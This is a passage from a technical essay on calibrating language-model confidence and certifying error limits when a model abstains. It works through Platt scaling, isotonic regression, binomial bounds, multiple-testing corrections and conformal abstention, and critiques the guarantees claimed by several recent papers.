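With two options, the sum has one term, and the answer with the smaller r has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three, two answers can swap places, as in an example from Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*:

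| Answer | Logits of the three options | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first answer has two moderately improbable alternatives, and a higher temperature raises the probability of both relative to the top option. The second has one alternative that was already almost as probable as the top option and another that is very improbable. The second answer's sum therefore grows less, so its confidence falls less.

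Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because they require finely tuned logits. That argument is too strong, since only the temperature at which two answers tie has to be exact, and the answers can remain swapped over a wide range of temperatures above it. Still, in their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE of three networks but hardly changed their performance when abstaining.

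### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

To measure how much a better ranking could achieve, one can compare a system with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. If a is the accuracy when the system answers everything and c is the answer rate, the ideal selective accuracy is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the difference between this ideal and a system's actual selective accuracy. In the invented test, a is 0.66. At an answer rate of 40%, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 90%, so the gap is 10 points. At an answer rate of 80%, the ideal is 0.66/0.80 = 82.5% and the actual accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 7.5 points.

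They attribute the gap to five sources: inherently unpredictable outcomes, a model too limited to find the best answer, a score that ranks answers badly, sampling error, and practical problems such as incomplete training or distribution shift.

Their paper also states that the sum of five corresponding terms is an upper bound on the gap, but the gap can exceed that sum. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question, "yes" is correct with probability 30% each time, and the score is unrelated to correctness. At an answer rate of 30%, the gap is 100% − 30% = 70 points. The term for unpredictable outcomes is 30 points, and the terms for the model's limits and for ranking are zero. With a large test set and no distribution shift, the other two terms are too small to cover the remaining 40 points.

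One part of their analysis is exact. The gap is the sum of two differences:

gap = (ideal accuracy − accuracy with the best possible ranking) + (accuracy with the best possible ranking − actual accuracy)

The best possible ranking orders answers by their true probability of being correct, which nobody knows in practice. For illustration, suppose the recalibrated scores in the invented test conceal these probabilities:

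| Calibrated score | Questions | True probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 0.30 |

At an answer rate of 40%, the system accepts everything with a score of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time. The best ranking would accept the first and third rows, with an expected accuracy of 97.5%. Even that ranking would leave 2.5 points of the ten-point gap to perfect accuracy, so the other 7.5 points are due to the score. No strictly increasing recalibration can recover them, because it cannot separate the third row from the fourth.

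A score can recover them only with additional information about each question. On CIFAR-100, combining the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than any other method Rabanser and Papernot tried. These experiments used image classifiers, so they support the general point about ranking but do not show how much a language model would gain.

### Groups of questions hidden by the average

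In the table above, a calibrated score of 0.60 covers both answers that are almost always right and answers that are usually wrong. The loss from this variation is called the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. Everyone in one subgroup may have cancer, while only 20% of another do.

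The Brier score separates this problem from miscalibration. Let C be the accuracy among all answers with the same score, and let Q be the true probability that the particular answer is correct. Then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which no score can remove. If the two cancer subgroups are equally large, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and the irreducible loss is 0.08, for a Brier score of 0.24. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration loss, which is already 0.

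Q can't be observed for a single question, but we can measure accuracy in groups of questions with the same score. The variance in accuracy between the groups is a lower bound on the grouping loss. If answers with a score of 0.7 fall into two equal groups with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It could be much larger, because Q may also vary within each group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this bound and correct for binning, which inflates the estimate by placing answers with different scores in the same bin. They found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language classifiers, especially under distribution shift.

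Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same effect in generated answers. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used SelfCheckGPT to score confidence in the answers. Confidence was close to accuracy overall and reasonably close for answers about Americans and French people, but it was far off for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Answers about well-known people tended to be better calibrated than those about obscure people.

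The estimated grouping loss for these birth-date answers was still only about a sixth of the calibration loss. The estimate is a lower bound and an average over all questions, so it can be small even when confidence is badly off for a few groups. When the models stated their confidence in numbers, the calibration loss was at least about ten times the estimated grouping loss in every test. Recalibrating each group separately reduced both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

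An abstaining system with a low selective error overall may still be unreliable for a user whose questions fall in a hidden group. If 5% of the questions it answers are about one country, it could have a selective error of 5% with every one of those answers wrong. Multicalibration reduces this risk for groups specified in advance. It cannot be extended to single questions because, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general.

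One practical check on a confidence score is to train a second model to predict which answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the score does, the score doesn't use some of the available information. Rabanser and Papernot cite a proof that a score is multicalibrated over a rich enough collection of groups when no such predictor can improve on it.

### Why calibration is hard to verify

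The proofs so far treat the true calibration error as known. In practice, one has to estimate it from a sample, usually with bins, which can hide some of the error. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a model gives 75 correct answers a score of 0.749 and 25 wrong answers a score of 0.751. If one bin covers 0.7 to 0.8, its mean score is 0.7495 and its accuracy is 0.75, so the binned ECE is only 0.0005. But a system with a threshold of 0.75 would accept only the 25 wrong answers.

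Narrower bins would expose this case, but they can make calibrated scores look miscalibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample of any size, all the scores differ, so each score has only one answer and its measured accuracy is either 0 or 1. The gap between score and measured accuracy is therefore at least 1/3 for every answer, although the true calibration error is zero.

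Rossellini and colleagues prove that more sophisticated procedures cannot avoid this difficulty. Suppose a method takes n labelled answers and returns a scoring function whose true ECE is guaranteed to be low whatever distribution the data come from. Unless outcomes are almost fully predictable, that function must, with high probability, be a step function on most questions, taking at most about n² different values there.

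The proof compares the original distribution with a fixed pool of n² examples drawn from it. If all the scores in the pool differ, each score has a single outcome, right or wrong, so scores between 0 and 1 have a large ECE on the pool. But more than half the time, a random sample of n answers from the pool contains no repeats, and such a sample can't be distinguished from one drawn from the original distribution. The guarantee has to hold for the pool too, so the scores must repeat.

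Gupta and colleagues had already proved a related result for unlimited data. They require the recalibrated score to be within a margin ε of the true accuracy at that score, with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled sample and a new question. If a strictly increasing function such as Platt scaling met this requirement for every distribution, the recalibrated score plus or minus ε would be a confidence interval for the accuracy at each original score.

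For continuous scores, any interval valid for all distributions must also contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, with probability 1 − δ. The intervals must therefore be wide when outcomes are close to coin flips. Gupta and colleagues derive 2ε ≥ 0.5 − δ, so with δ = 0.1 the margin ε cannot fall below 0.2, no matter how many labels you collect.

These worst-case results do not show that Platt scaling works badly on any particular dataset, and one can estimate ECE for continuous scores by assuming, for example, that accuracy changes smoothly with the score. The results also do not apply to scores with few possible values, such as most stated confidence or the agreement among ten answers. Each value recurs, so one can measure the accuracy of the answers with that value if the sample is large enough. Calibration is therefore easier to check when stated confidence is in round numbers, although a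 threshold is harder to adjust.

Platt scaling has a second weakness, which more data cannot fix. It has only two adjustable numbers, a slope and a shift, so it cannot match every pattern of accuracy. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores in which it stays miscalibrated even with infinite data. The same can happen with three equally common scores:

| Original score | Log-odds | Actual accuracy | Score after Platt scaling |
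|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 46% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 83% | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 86% | 0.90 |

With unlimited labels, Platt scaling leaves these scores unchanged. Its best fit requires the errors to average zero and to have no linear trend with the log-odds. The errors here, −4, +8 and −4 percentage points at evenly spaced log-odds, already meet both conditions. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would have a selective error of 14%, although the score implies 10%. Histogram binning would correct all three scores.

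### What binning and isotonic regression can guarantee

Binning avoids the impossibility results because it returns only a few different scores. Gupta and colleagues prove that if one fixes B bins in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every bin satisfies

|true accuracy − measured accuracy| ≤ √(2V ln(3B/δ) / N) + 3 ln(3B/δ) / N

Here N is the number of labelled answers in the bin, and V is the variance of their marks, which equals p(1 − p) if the measured accuracy is p. The result holds for any distribution, provided the labelled and future questions are drawn independently from it.

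With ten bins, δ = 0.05 and a bin of 1,000 answers, 90% of them correct, the margin is 0.034 + 0.019 = 0.053. A system that answers only questions in that bin has a selective error of at most 15.3%, with 95% confidence. With 100 answers in the bin, the margin grows to about 0.30, which is too wide to be useful. To avoid bins with too few answers, Gupta and colleagues use one part of the labelled sample to set boundaries that give each bin roughly the same number of answers, and another part to measure accuracy.

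Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the same labels it uses to measure accuracy, so this formula does not cover it. Rossellini and colleagues instead prove a bound on a different measure, the cutoff calibration error:

cutoff calibration error = the largest value of |E[(Y − S) × 1(S is in I)]| over all intervals I

The factor 1(S is in I) is 1 when the score falls inside the interval and 0 otherwise. For the interval from t to 1, the quantity is the gap between accuracy and mean score among accepted answers, multiplied by the answer rate. Cutoff calibration error is never larger than ECE, but it covers every possible threshold, and one can estimate it from a sample even when scores are continuous. In the example with scores of 0.749 and 0.751, the interval from 0.75 to 1 contains a quarter of the answers, all wrong, so the cutoff calibration error is at least 0.25 × 0.751, or about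 0.19.

For isotonic regression fitted on n labelled answers, Rossellini and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

cutoff calibration error ≤ (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n

With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 30 + 5.43 = 35.43. An error of at most 0.05 therefore requires n = (35.43/0.05)², or about 502,000 labels. Even then, confidence could exceed accuracy by 0.05/0.5 = 10 percentage points at an answer rate of 50%, and by 0.05/0.05 = 100 percentage points, the largest gap possible, at an answer rate of 5%.

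This worst-case bound is loose. Most of the 30 comes from general inequalities that overstate the sampling error. The proof adds two such errors, and for answers marked right or wrong, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits each to 2√(ln(4/δ) / (2n)). With δ = 0.05, the total is at most about 5.92/√n, which reduces the requirement from 502,000 labels to about 14,000. Real data may need fewer still. Shen's tests often found a low ECE after isotonic regression on 200 labels, but those were measurements on particular datasets, not guarantees.

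Rossellini and colleagues also propose a safeguard for Platt scaling. It estimates the cutoff calibration error of the fitted scores and, if the estimate is too high, replaces every score with the average accuracy. This makes a bound possible, but identical scores cannot help choose which questions to answer.

Bairaktari and colleagues criticize cutoff calibration error because it compares a user's decisions only with rules that never reverse the order of the scores. They prove that no measure can both limit the loss from every decision based directly on the scores and approach zero on large samples of perfectly calibrated scores. They propose that users round each score to a bin before deciding. Binned ECE then does limit the loss, though halving its sampling error takes about eight times as many labels. They also introduce a measure called SCDL, whose sampling error halves with about four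 times as many labels. Their criticism of cutoff calibration error matters less for a system with a single threshold, because such a system already accepts higher scores before lower ones.

If the threshold is fixed in advance, a developer can skip calibration and directly estimate the selective error, which is the error rate among answers scored above the threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 labelled answers above the threshold are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

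## Proofs that limit the error rate among answered questions

A developer who has not fixed a threshold in advance can use the labels to find the loosest one that keeps selective error below a limit α. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does this with any confidence score, because its proof relies only on counting errors among the accepted answers.

The guarantee would hold even if the score were a random number, but such a score could prevent the system from answering any questions. If a model is wrong on 30% of questions and the score is unrelated to correctness, about 30% of the accepted answers are wrong at every threshold. With a limit of 5%, the procedure will almost always find no acceptable threshold, so the system has to abstain on everything.

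### From a labelled sample to a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and its successors for language models have the same four steps:

1. Run the finished system on a labelled sample, and record the score of each answer and whether it is right.
2. List candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted answers m and the errors w among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on the selective error.
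4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, abstain on every question.

The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value b that solves

Σ C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, w

The left side is the probability of w or fewer errors in m answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, the probability of w or fewer errors would be less than δ.

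Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labelled answers, of which 6 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but a system with a true rate of 5% would make six or fewer errors about 12% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the true rate is 5.8%, so the developer can certify a limit of 6% but not 5%. The developer could certify 5% with four errors in 200, or with 12 in 400, which is the same observed rate of 3%. Even with no errors, the developer needs at least 59 accepted answers to certify 5%, and 299 to certify 1%.

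Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, w/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)). In the same case it gives 3% + 8.7% = 11.7%, about twice the exact bound. It requires 600 accepted answers with no errors to certify a limit of 5%.

### The correction for trying many thresholds

Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ for one threshold chosen without looking at the labels. If a developer tests 20 thresholds that are all slightly too loose, with δ = 0.05, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 64%. In practice, the thresholds accept many of the same answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

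The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The developer fixes K thresholds before seeing the labels and tests each at δ/K, so the chances of a false pass add up to at most δ. With 20 thresholds, each test uses 0.0025 instead of 0.05. A threshold that accepts 200 answers could then have at most two errors, instead of four, and still pass the test for a 5% error limit.

Another remedy is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (Kotte, 2026) gives the proof. Consider the first threshold in the order whose true selective error exceeds α. Later thresholds are tested only if this one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof does not require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens. But the strictest thresholds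 accept few answers. If the first one accepts only 50, it fails the test for a 5% limit even with no errors, and testing stops.

A developer can also choose the threshold on one labelled sample and test only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for this approach and for the Bonferroni correction. The paper uses the proof checker Lean to assess answers to maths problems.

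Tests with a Bonferroni correction can retain more answers than a method with a weaker guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared tests of 20 thresholds at δ/20 with their own method, which limits selective error only on average over labelled samples. The corrected tests retained more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons and fewer in six. In one of the 51, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with selective error limited to 20%. The corrected tests retained 99.9% of the answers with an error rate of 16.0%, while the other method retained 77.5% with an error rate of 7.8%.

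### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to reduce the number of tests. They sort the labelled answers by score and test the threshold in the middle. If it passes, they move halfway towards the loosest remaining threshold, and otherwise halfway towards the strictest. A sample of 5,000 answers takes 13 steps, so they test each threshold at δ/13 instead of δ/5,000.

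The proof treats these 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, but every threshold after the first depends on the labels. Dividing by 13 is enough if the true selective error never falls as the threshold loosens, because the search can then reach its first false approval along only one path. If the error can both rise and fall, a safe correction has to count every threshold the search might have visited.

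Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, that the search may not end at a threshold that meets the limit, because selective error can rise or fall as the threshold increases. However, the algorithm also returns the upper bound for its final threshold, so a developer can detect this failure by comparing the bound with the limit.

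Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, whose images fall into ten categories, they limited the error rate to 1%. The classifier then answered for 78.6% of about 5,000 test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

The reported bounds are lower than the stated δ allows. In the labelled sample for the 1% limit, the classifier accepted about 3,911 images and got about 31 wrong. The table gives a bound of 0.99%, but the exact bound for these counts is about 1.3% at δ = 0.001, or about 1.5% with the correction for 13 steps. Other rows show similar gaps. The test results suggest that the thresholds worked well, but the labelled samples were too small to certify these limits with 99.9% confidence.

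### COIN and CIC

COIN, from Wang, Duan and colleagues, applies the same steps to question answering. It uses uncertainty scores, so a higher threshold is looser. Its formal rule selects the highest threshold that passes at the full δ, provided all lower thresholds also pass at the full δ. This is testing in a fixed order, and Wang, Duan and colleagues say it avoids the Bonferroni correction.

Taken literally, the rule would often approve nothing. A very low threshold may accept only one answer, and even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is still 95%. The part of the paper on implementation describes a different rule, which selects the highest threshold that passes and relies on selective error being "near-monotonic" in the threshold. The fixed-order proof does not cover the second rule, because that rule can approve a threshold after a stricter one has failed.

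In 100 random splits of each dataset into labelled and test questions, COIN's average test error stayed below the limit. But a guarantee with δ = 0.05 concerns how often the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeds the limit, and this can happen more than 5% of the time even when the average error is below the limit. One of COIN's results may reflect this difference between average error and how often the limit is exceeded. With a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model and a limit of 25% on CommonsenseQA, COIN retained 92% of the correct answers using Hoeffding's bound but 13 percentage points fewer using the exact bound.

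The exact bound is never higher than Hoeffding's, so with the same rule and data it can't accept fewer answers. The likely explanation is that Wang, Duan and colleagues counted a split as zero if its test error exceeded the limit, which must have happened more often with the exact bound. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since the error rate in a test sample can exceed the limit even when the true rate does not. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), which uses COIN's exact bound as a baseline, reports a violation rate as well as an average.

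Dong and Shinnou (2026) propose a newer method, CIC, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their main theorem covers testing K thresholds fixed in advance, each at δ/K, and is valid for independent draws from one distribution. The algorithm they ran instead tries every score in the labelled sample as a threshold, uses the full δ each time, and continues after a failure. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure, so neither their theorem nor the proof for fixed-sequence testing covers their experiments.

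The results still show how much the answer rate depends on the model and the score. The table gives CIC's results on TriviaQA with semantic entropy and the exact bound, averaged over the splits in which it found a threshold:

| Model | Error rate if all answered | Answer rate, 5% limit | Splits without a threshold, 5% limit | Answer rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 of 100 | 56.7% |
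| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 of 100 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 of 100 | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 of 100 | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 of 100 | 99.9% |

Llama made more errors overall than the largest Qwen model but could answer more questions within the 5% limit, which suggests that semantic entropy ranked Llama's answers better. With Hoeffding's bound, CIC found no threshold for the other four models at 5% in any split.

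A guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows at most 5% of all labelled samples to produce a bad threshold, but more than 5% of the approved thresholds can be bad. If no threshold truly meets the error limit, every approval is a mistake. In one of the hardest cases, CommonsenseQA with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, CIC approved a threshold at a 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those splits was 5.5%. A developer who tries several scores or prompts until one passes is running more tests, all of which must be included in the correction for multiple testing.

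### Conformal abstention and two kinds of limit

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem of many thresholds by limiting a different quantity. They count an error only if the system answers and is wrong, and divide by all questions, including those on which it abstains. The result can be called the answered-and-wrong rate:

answered-and-wrong rate = answer rate × selective error

Loosening the threshold can increase the number of wrong answers but never reduce it. Selective error, the error rate among answered questions, can rise or fall because the number of answered questions also changes.

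Their method, conformal abstention, chooses the loosest threshold at which the number k of answered-and-wrong cases among n labelled questions satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next question as another wrong answer, the worst case. If the labelled questions and the next one are exchangeable, any of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of answering it wrongly is at most α. With 200 labelled questions and α = 5%, the rule allows up to nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just below 5%.

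This limit holds on average over labelled samples. If a developer wants 95% confidence in the particular threshold, the exact binomial bound allows only four wrong answers among the 200 questions. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple thresholds, because loosening the threshold never lowers the answered-and-wrong rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe several versions of this stronger guarantee.

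A limit on the answered-and-wrong rate can leave the selective error high if the system answers few questions:

| Answer rate | Highest selective error if the answered-and-wrong rate is at most 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

At an answer rate of 20%, a system can meet the 5% limit while a quarter of its answers are wrong. In the example with 200 labelled questions, it might answer 40 and get nine wrong. The answered-and-wrong rate may be useful to an operator who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers sent out, but a person reading an answer needs to know the selective error.

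Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal abstention with Google's Gemini Pro. Their confidence score was how many of ten extra samples agreed with the main answer, as judged by the same model. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, this score led to about as much abstention as using the answer's probability as the score. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset with some long answers, it led to less abstention for the same limit on the error rate. They also tested choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit. With small labelled samples, the error rate under this rule could exceed the limit.

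Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that correctness among answered questions is more useful than the answered-and-wrong rate. In their variant, the user chooses the answer rate instead of an error limit. If the threshold is the score below which 60% of the labelled answers' uncertainties fall, the answer rate on new questions will be about 60% on average, by the same exchangeability argument. They then use Bayes' rule to derive a lower bound on accuracy among the answers:

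accuracy among answers ≥ (share of correct answers kept / answer rate) × overall accuracy

Xu and colleagues bound the first two quantities but set the overall accuracy equal to the accuracy c/n in the labelled sample, though the true accuracy may be lower. If 140 of 200 labelled answers are correct, the sample accuracy is 70%, but a one-sided 95% lower bound is only about 64%. The formula could then overstate the accuracy among answers by up to a tenth, so its result is not guaranteed. Their best score, based on how the model's internal states change from layer to layer, gave an average accuracy of 75% among answered questions on six datasets, which is a selective error of 25%.

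### When a limit is out of reach

Kotte also asked when a guarantee on selective error is possible. The study covered eight datasets and six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions, classification, finding names in text and extracting data into a fixed format. Where an output could be partly right, the error was a number between 0 and 1.

Kotte chose heuristic thresholds on labelled data, without an upper confidence bound, to keep the error rate at or below 10%. The error rate still exceeded 10% in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, depending on the score, even with abstention on about 85% of inputs. With no threshold, it exceeded 10% in 90% of settings. With certified thresholds, it never exceeded the target in this comparison, and only 7.5% of inputs went unanswered, but these figures cover only the settings that Kotte's procedure could certify. Most of those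 were easy, so the two abstention rates are not comparable.

Some abstention is unavoidable whenever the error rate without abstention, μ, is above the limit α. If the system abstains on a share A of questions, at most A of all questions can be errors it has avoided. The questions it answers contribute at most α(1 − A). Therefore

μ ≤ A + α(1 − A), which gives A ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With a base error of 30% and a limit of 5%, the system must abstain on at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of questions. If it answered all of 1,000 questions, it would get 300 wrong. Abstaining on about 263 is enough only if it would have gotten all of those wrong. It then answers the other 737 and gets 37 wrong, which is about 5%.

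A more accurate model can lower this minimum, but no score or proof can. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was wrong 84% of the time. To keep errors to 10% of the questions it answers, it would have to abstain on at least 82% of all questions. The 72-billion-parameter version was wrong 70% of the time, which lowers the minimum to 67%. Real systems have to abstain more than the minimum because they also reject some correct answers that have low scores.

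Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit α, with α from 5% to 20% and δ = 0.1. Hoeffding's bound certified 51, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a test based on betting certified 80. In the betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets on each accepted output that the error rate is below α. If the true rate is α or higher, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so the chance of finishing with 1/δ units is at most δ. Over five random splits, the betting test certified 409 combinations in total, and one of them exceeded its limit on the test data.

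Kotte attributes the low number of certificates mainly to high base error rates, but the procedure also contributed. The fixed-order scan could start with a threshold that accepted only 20 outputs. None of the three tests can pass with 20 outputs at a limit of 20% or below, even if every output is perfect, so the scan stops there. At a limit of 10%, Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound needs 150 outputs without an error, while the exact binomial bound, which applies to answers that are simply right or wrong, needs 22. A scan that started with more outputs and used the exact bound could probably have certified more of the question-answering settings.

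An earlier version of Kotte's software searched all thresholds without stopping at the first failure. Kotte corrected this before reporting the certified results, but CIC has the same omission. Together, the two cases suggest that the stopping rule is easy to miss.

### Objections and replies

A limit on selective error does not limit the chance of error on the particular question a user has just asked. Limits for single questions are impossible in general, but a developer can get closer by certifying groups of questions separately, which requires more labels. With ten groups and a total δ of 0.05, each group needs at least 104 accepted answers without an error to certify a limit of 5%, even if its threshold is fixed in advance. A single overall limit would need only 59 such answers in one sample.

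A more practical objection is that the guarantee requires answers labeled as correct or incorrect. Labeling a few hundred answers may be affordable for a trivia service but not for a medical one, where a specialist must check each answer. The guarantee also covers only the system that produced those answers, including its prompt, sampling settings and scoring method. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* describes this as certifying the complete frozen pipeline. A new model version or a reworded request for confidence therefore requires new labels, and a change in the questions users ask can also invalidate the guarantee.

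The labels used to measure error may be wrong. On TriviaQA, COIN counts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is above 0.7, while CIC uses 0.6, so a 5% limit means different things in the two studies. A similarity check can also pass an answer with the wrong year, because the wording is almost identical to that of the right answer. If the grader wrongly passes four of every 100 accepted answers, a certified selective error of 5% could actually be 9%. *Certified Against Which Oracle* (2026) raises the same problem for systems that turn questions into database queries, where the reported risk depends on the labels obtained by running the queries.

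Developers can also measure the grader's errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers from Temporal Sequences by hand and found that two automatic graders based on shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes. They replaced these with a language model that rated similarity from 1 to 10, and chose a cut-off of 7, which left four mistakes. The rule used for abstention then gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%, so the true error rate should on average be at most five percentage points above the measured one. A developer who wants to limit the true error rate to 10% would therefore have to limit the measured rate to 5%, which means more abstention.

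A system can meet its error limit by answering almost nothing. If the limit is on the answered-and-wrong rate, a system that always abstains meets it. A limit on selective error is harder to meet this way, because the developer needs enough accepted answers in the labelled sample to certify it, but the answer rate can still be 1%. A developer can detect this by measuring the answer rate, which only requires running the system on new questions and counting how many it answers, without marking any of them.

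## Experiments with questions unlike the calibration sample

A recalibration function or a threshold works on new questions only if each score still corresponds to the same accuracy. Suppose a developer applies histogram binning to the invented test from earlier, this time with 1,000 labelled questions, and users then start asking about a different subject:

| Score | Share of questions, before and after | Accuracy in the labelled sample | Accuracy on the new questions |
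|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 30% | 15% |

In both cases, the average score is 0.66 and the system answers 40% of the questions with a threshold of 0.9. But the selective error rises from 10% to 30%. The developer cannot detect this from the scores, because their distribution is unchanged, and would have to mark some of the new answers to discover it.

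A certified threshold fails in the same way. The labelled sample has 400 answers with a score of 0.90, and 40 of them are wrong. If the developer fixed the threshold in advance, the exact binomial bound certifies an error rate of at most 13% at δ = 0.05, yet 30% of the new answers are wrong. The proof is still correct, but its assumption that labelled and future questions are independent draws from one distribution no longer holds. A developer who chose 0.9 because it worked on a benchmark relied on the same assumption, but only the certificate includes it as an explicit condition that someone has to check.

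*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a real case similar to this example in 22 models that answered multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence stayed high whether or not they picked a popular option, but their accuracy fell sharply when they picked the most popular ones. A confidence threshold chosen on questions where the popular option is usually right could therefore fail badly on questions where it is usually wrong.

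### New datasets

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* provides the clearest test of a recalibrated score on a new dataset. It fitted Platt scaling to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's P(True) scores on 500 TriviaQA questions, then applied the same function to other TriviaQA questions and to 500 from Natural Questions.

If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.65 would keep the selective error at or below 35%. The error was 23.0% on TriviaQA but 63.2% on Natural Questions. The answer rate fell from 40.2% to 21.2%, so confidence dropped on the harder questions, but not by enough. AUROC also fell from 0.779 to 0.648, and refitting Platt scaling on the new dataset would not have improved it.

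The error rates are somewhat too high because the grader required an exact match with a reference answer. In a check of 150 responses, a human reviewer helped by ChatGPT found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. These errors were spread about evenly over the two datasets, so strict grading probably doesn't explain most of the difference between them.

In June 2026, Kotte tested 16 transfers with a 10% limit on the error rate. Most involved finding names in text, with thresholds set on news stories and applied to two other collections. The rest applied thresholds set on TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16.

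No threshold could have met this limit without heavy abstention. The models' error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84% before any abstention. The earlier formula gives a minimum abstention rate of 33% for the lowest error rate and 82% for the highest. The few runs that met the limit abstained on nearly all inputs.

The result is also weaker evidence about certified thresholds than it seems, because Kotte could certify almost nothing at a 10% limit for finding names or answering questions even when the dataset stayed the same. A cleaner test would apply thresholds with a valid certificate on one dataset to a second dataset where the same limit is achievable.

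The calibration of stated confidence also varies between datasets. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, the average ECE of stated confidence over 11 models was 0.15 on the science questions of SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. A recalibration function that corrected the error on SciQ would leave most of the error on PopQA.

### New wording

Rewording the instructions seems to do less damage than changing the questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten confidence scores on four question-answering datasets, with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Its measure of robustness is

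robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the score across the versions

On SciQ and PopQA, all ten scores had a robustness between 0.89 and 0.99. A probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the answer was the least robust. At a robustness of 0.95, the score for a typical answer has a standard deviation of 0.05, which matters mainly when the score is close to the threshold. Meyer and colleagues found that such shifts can reverse some decisions at a threshold of 0.8.

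This measure compares only versions of the instructions that led to equivalent answers, so it excludes cases in which rewording changed the answer. It also doesn't account for whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show whether selective error at a fixed threshold went up.

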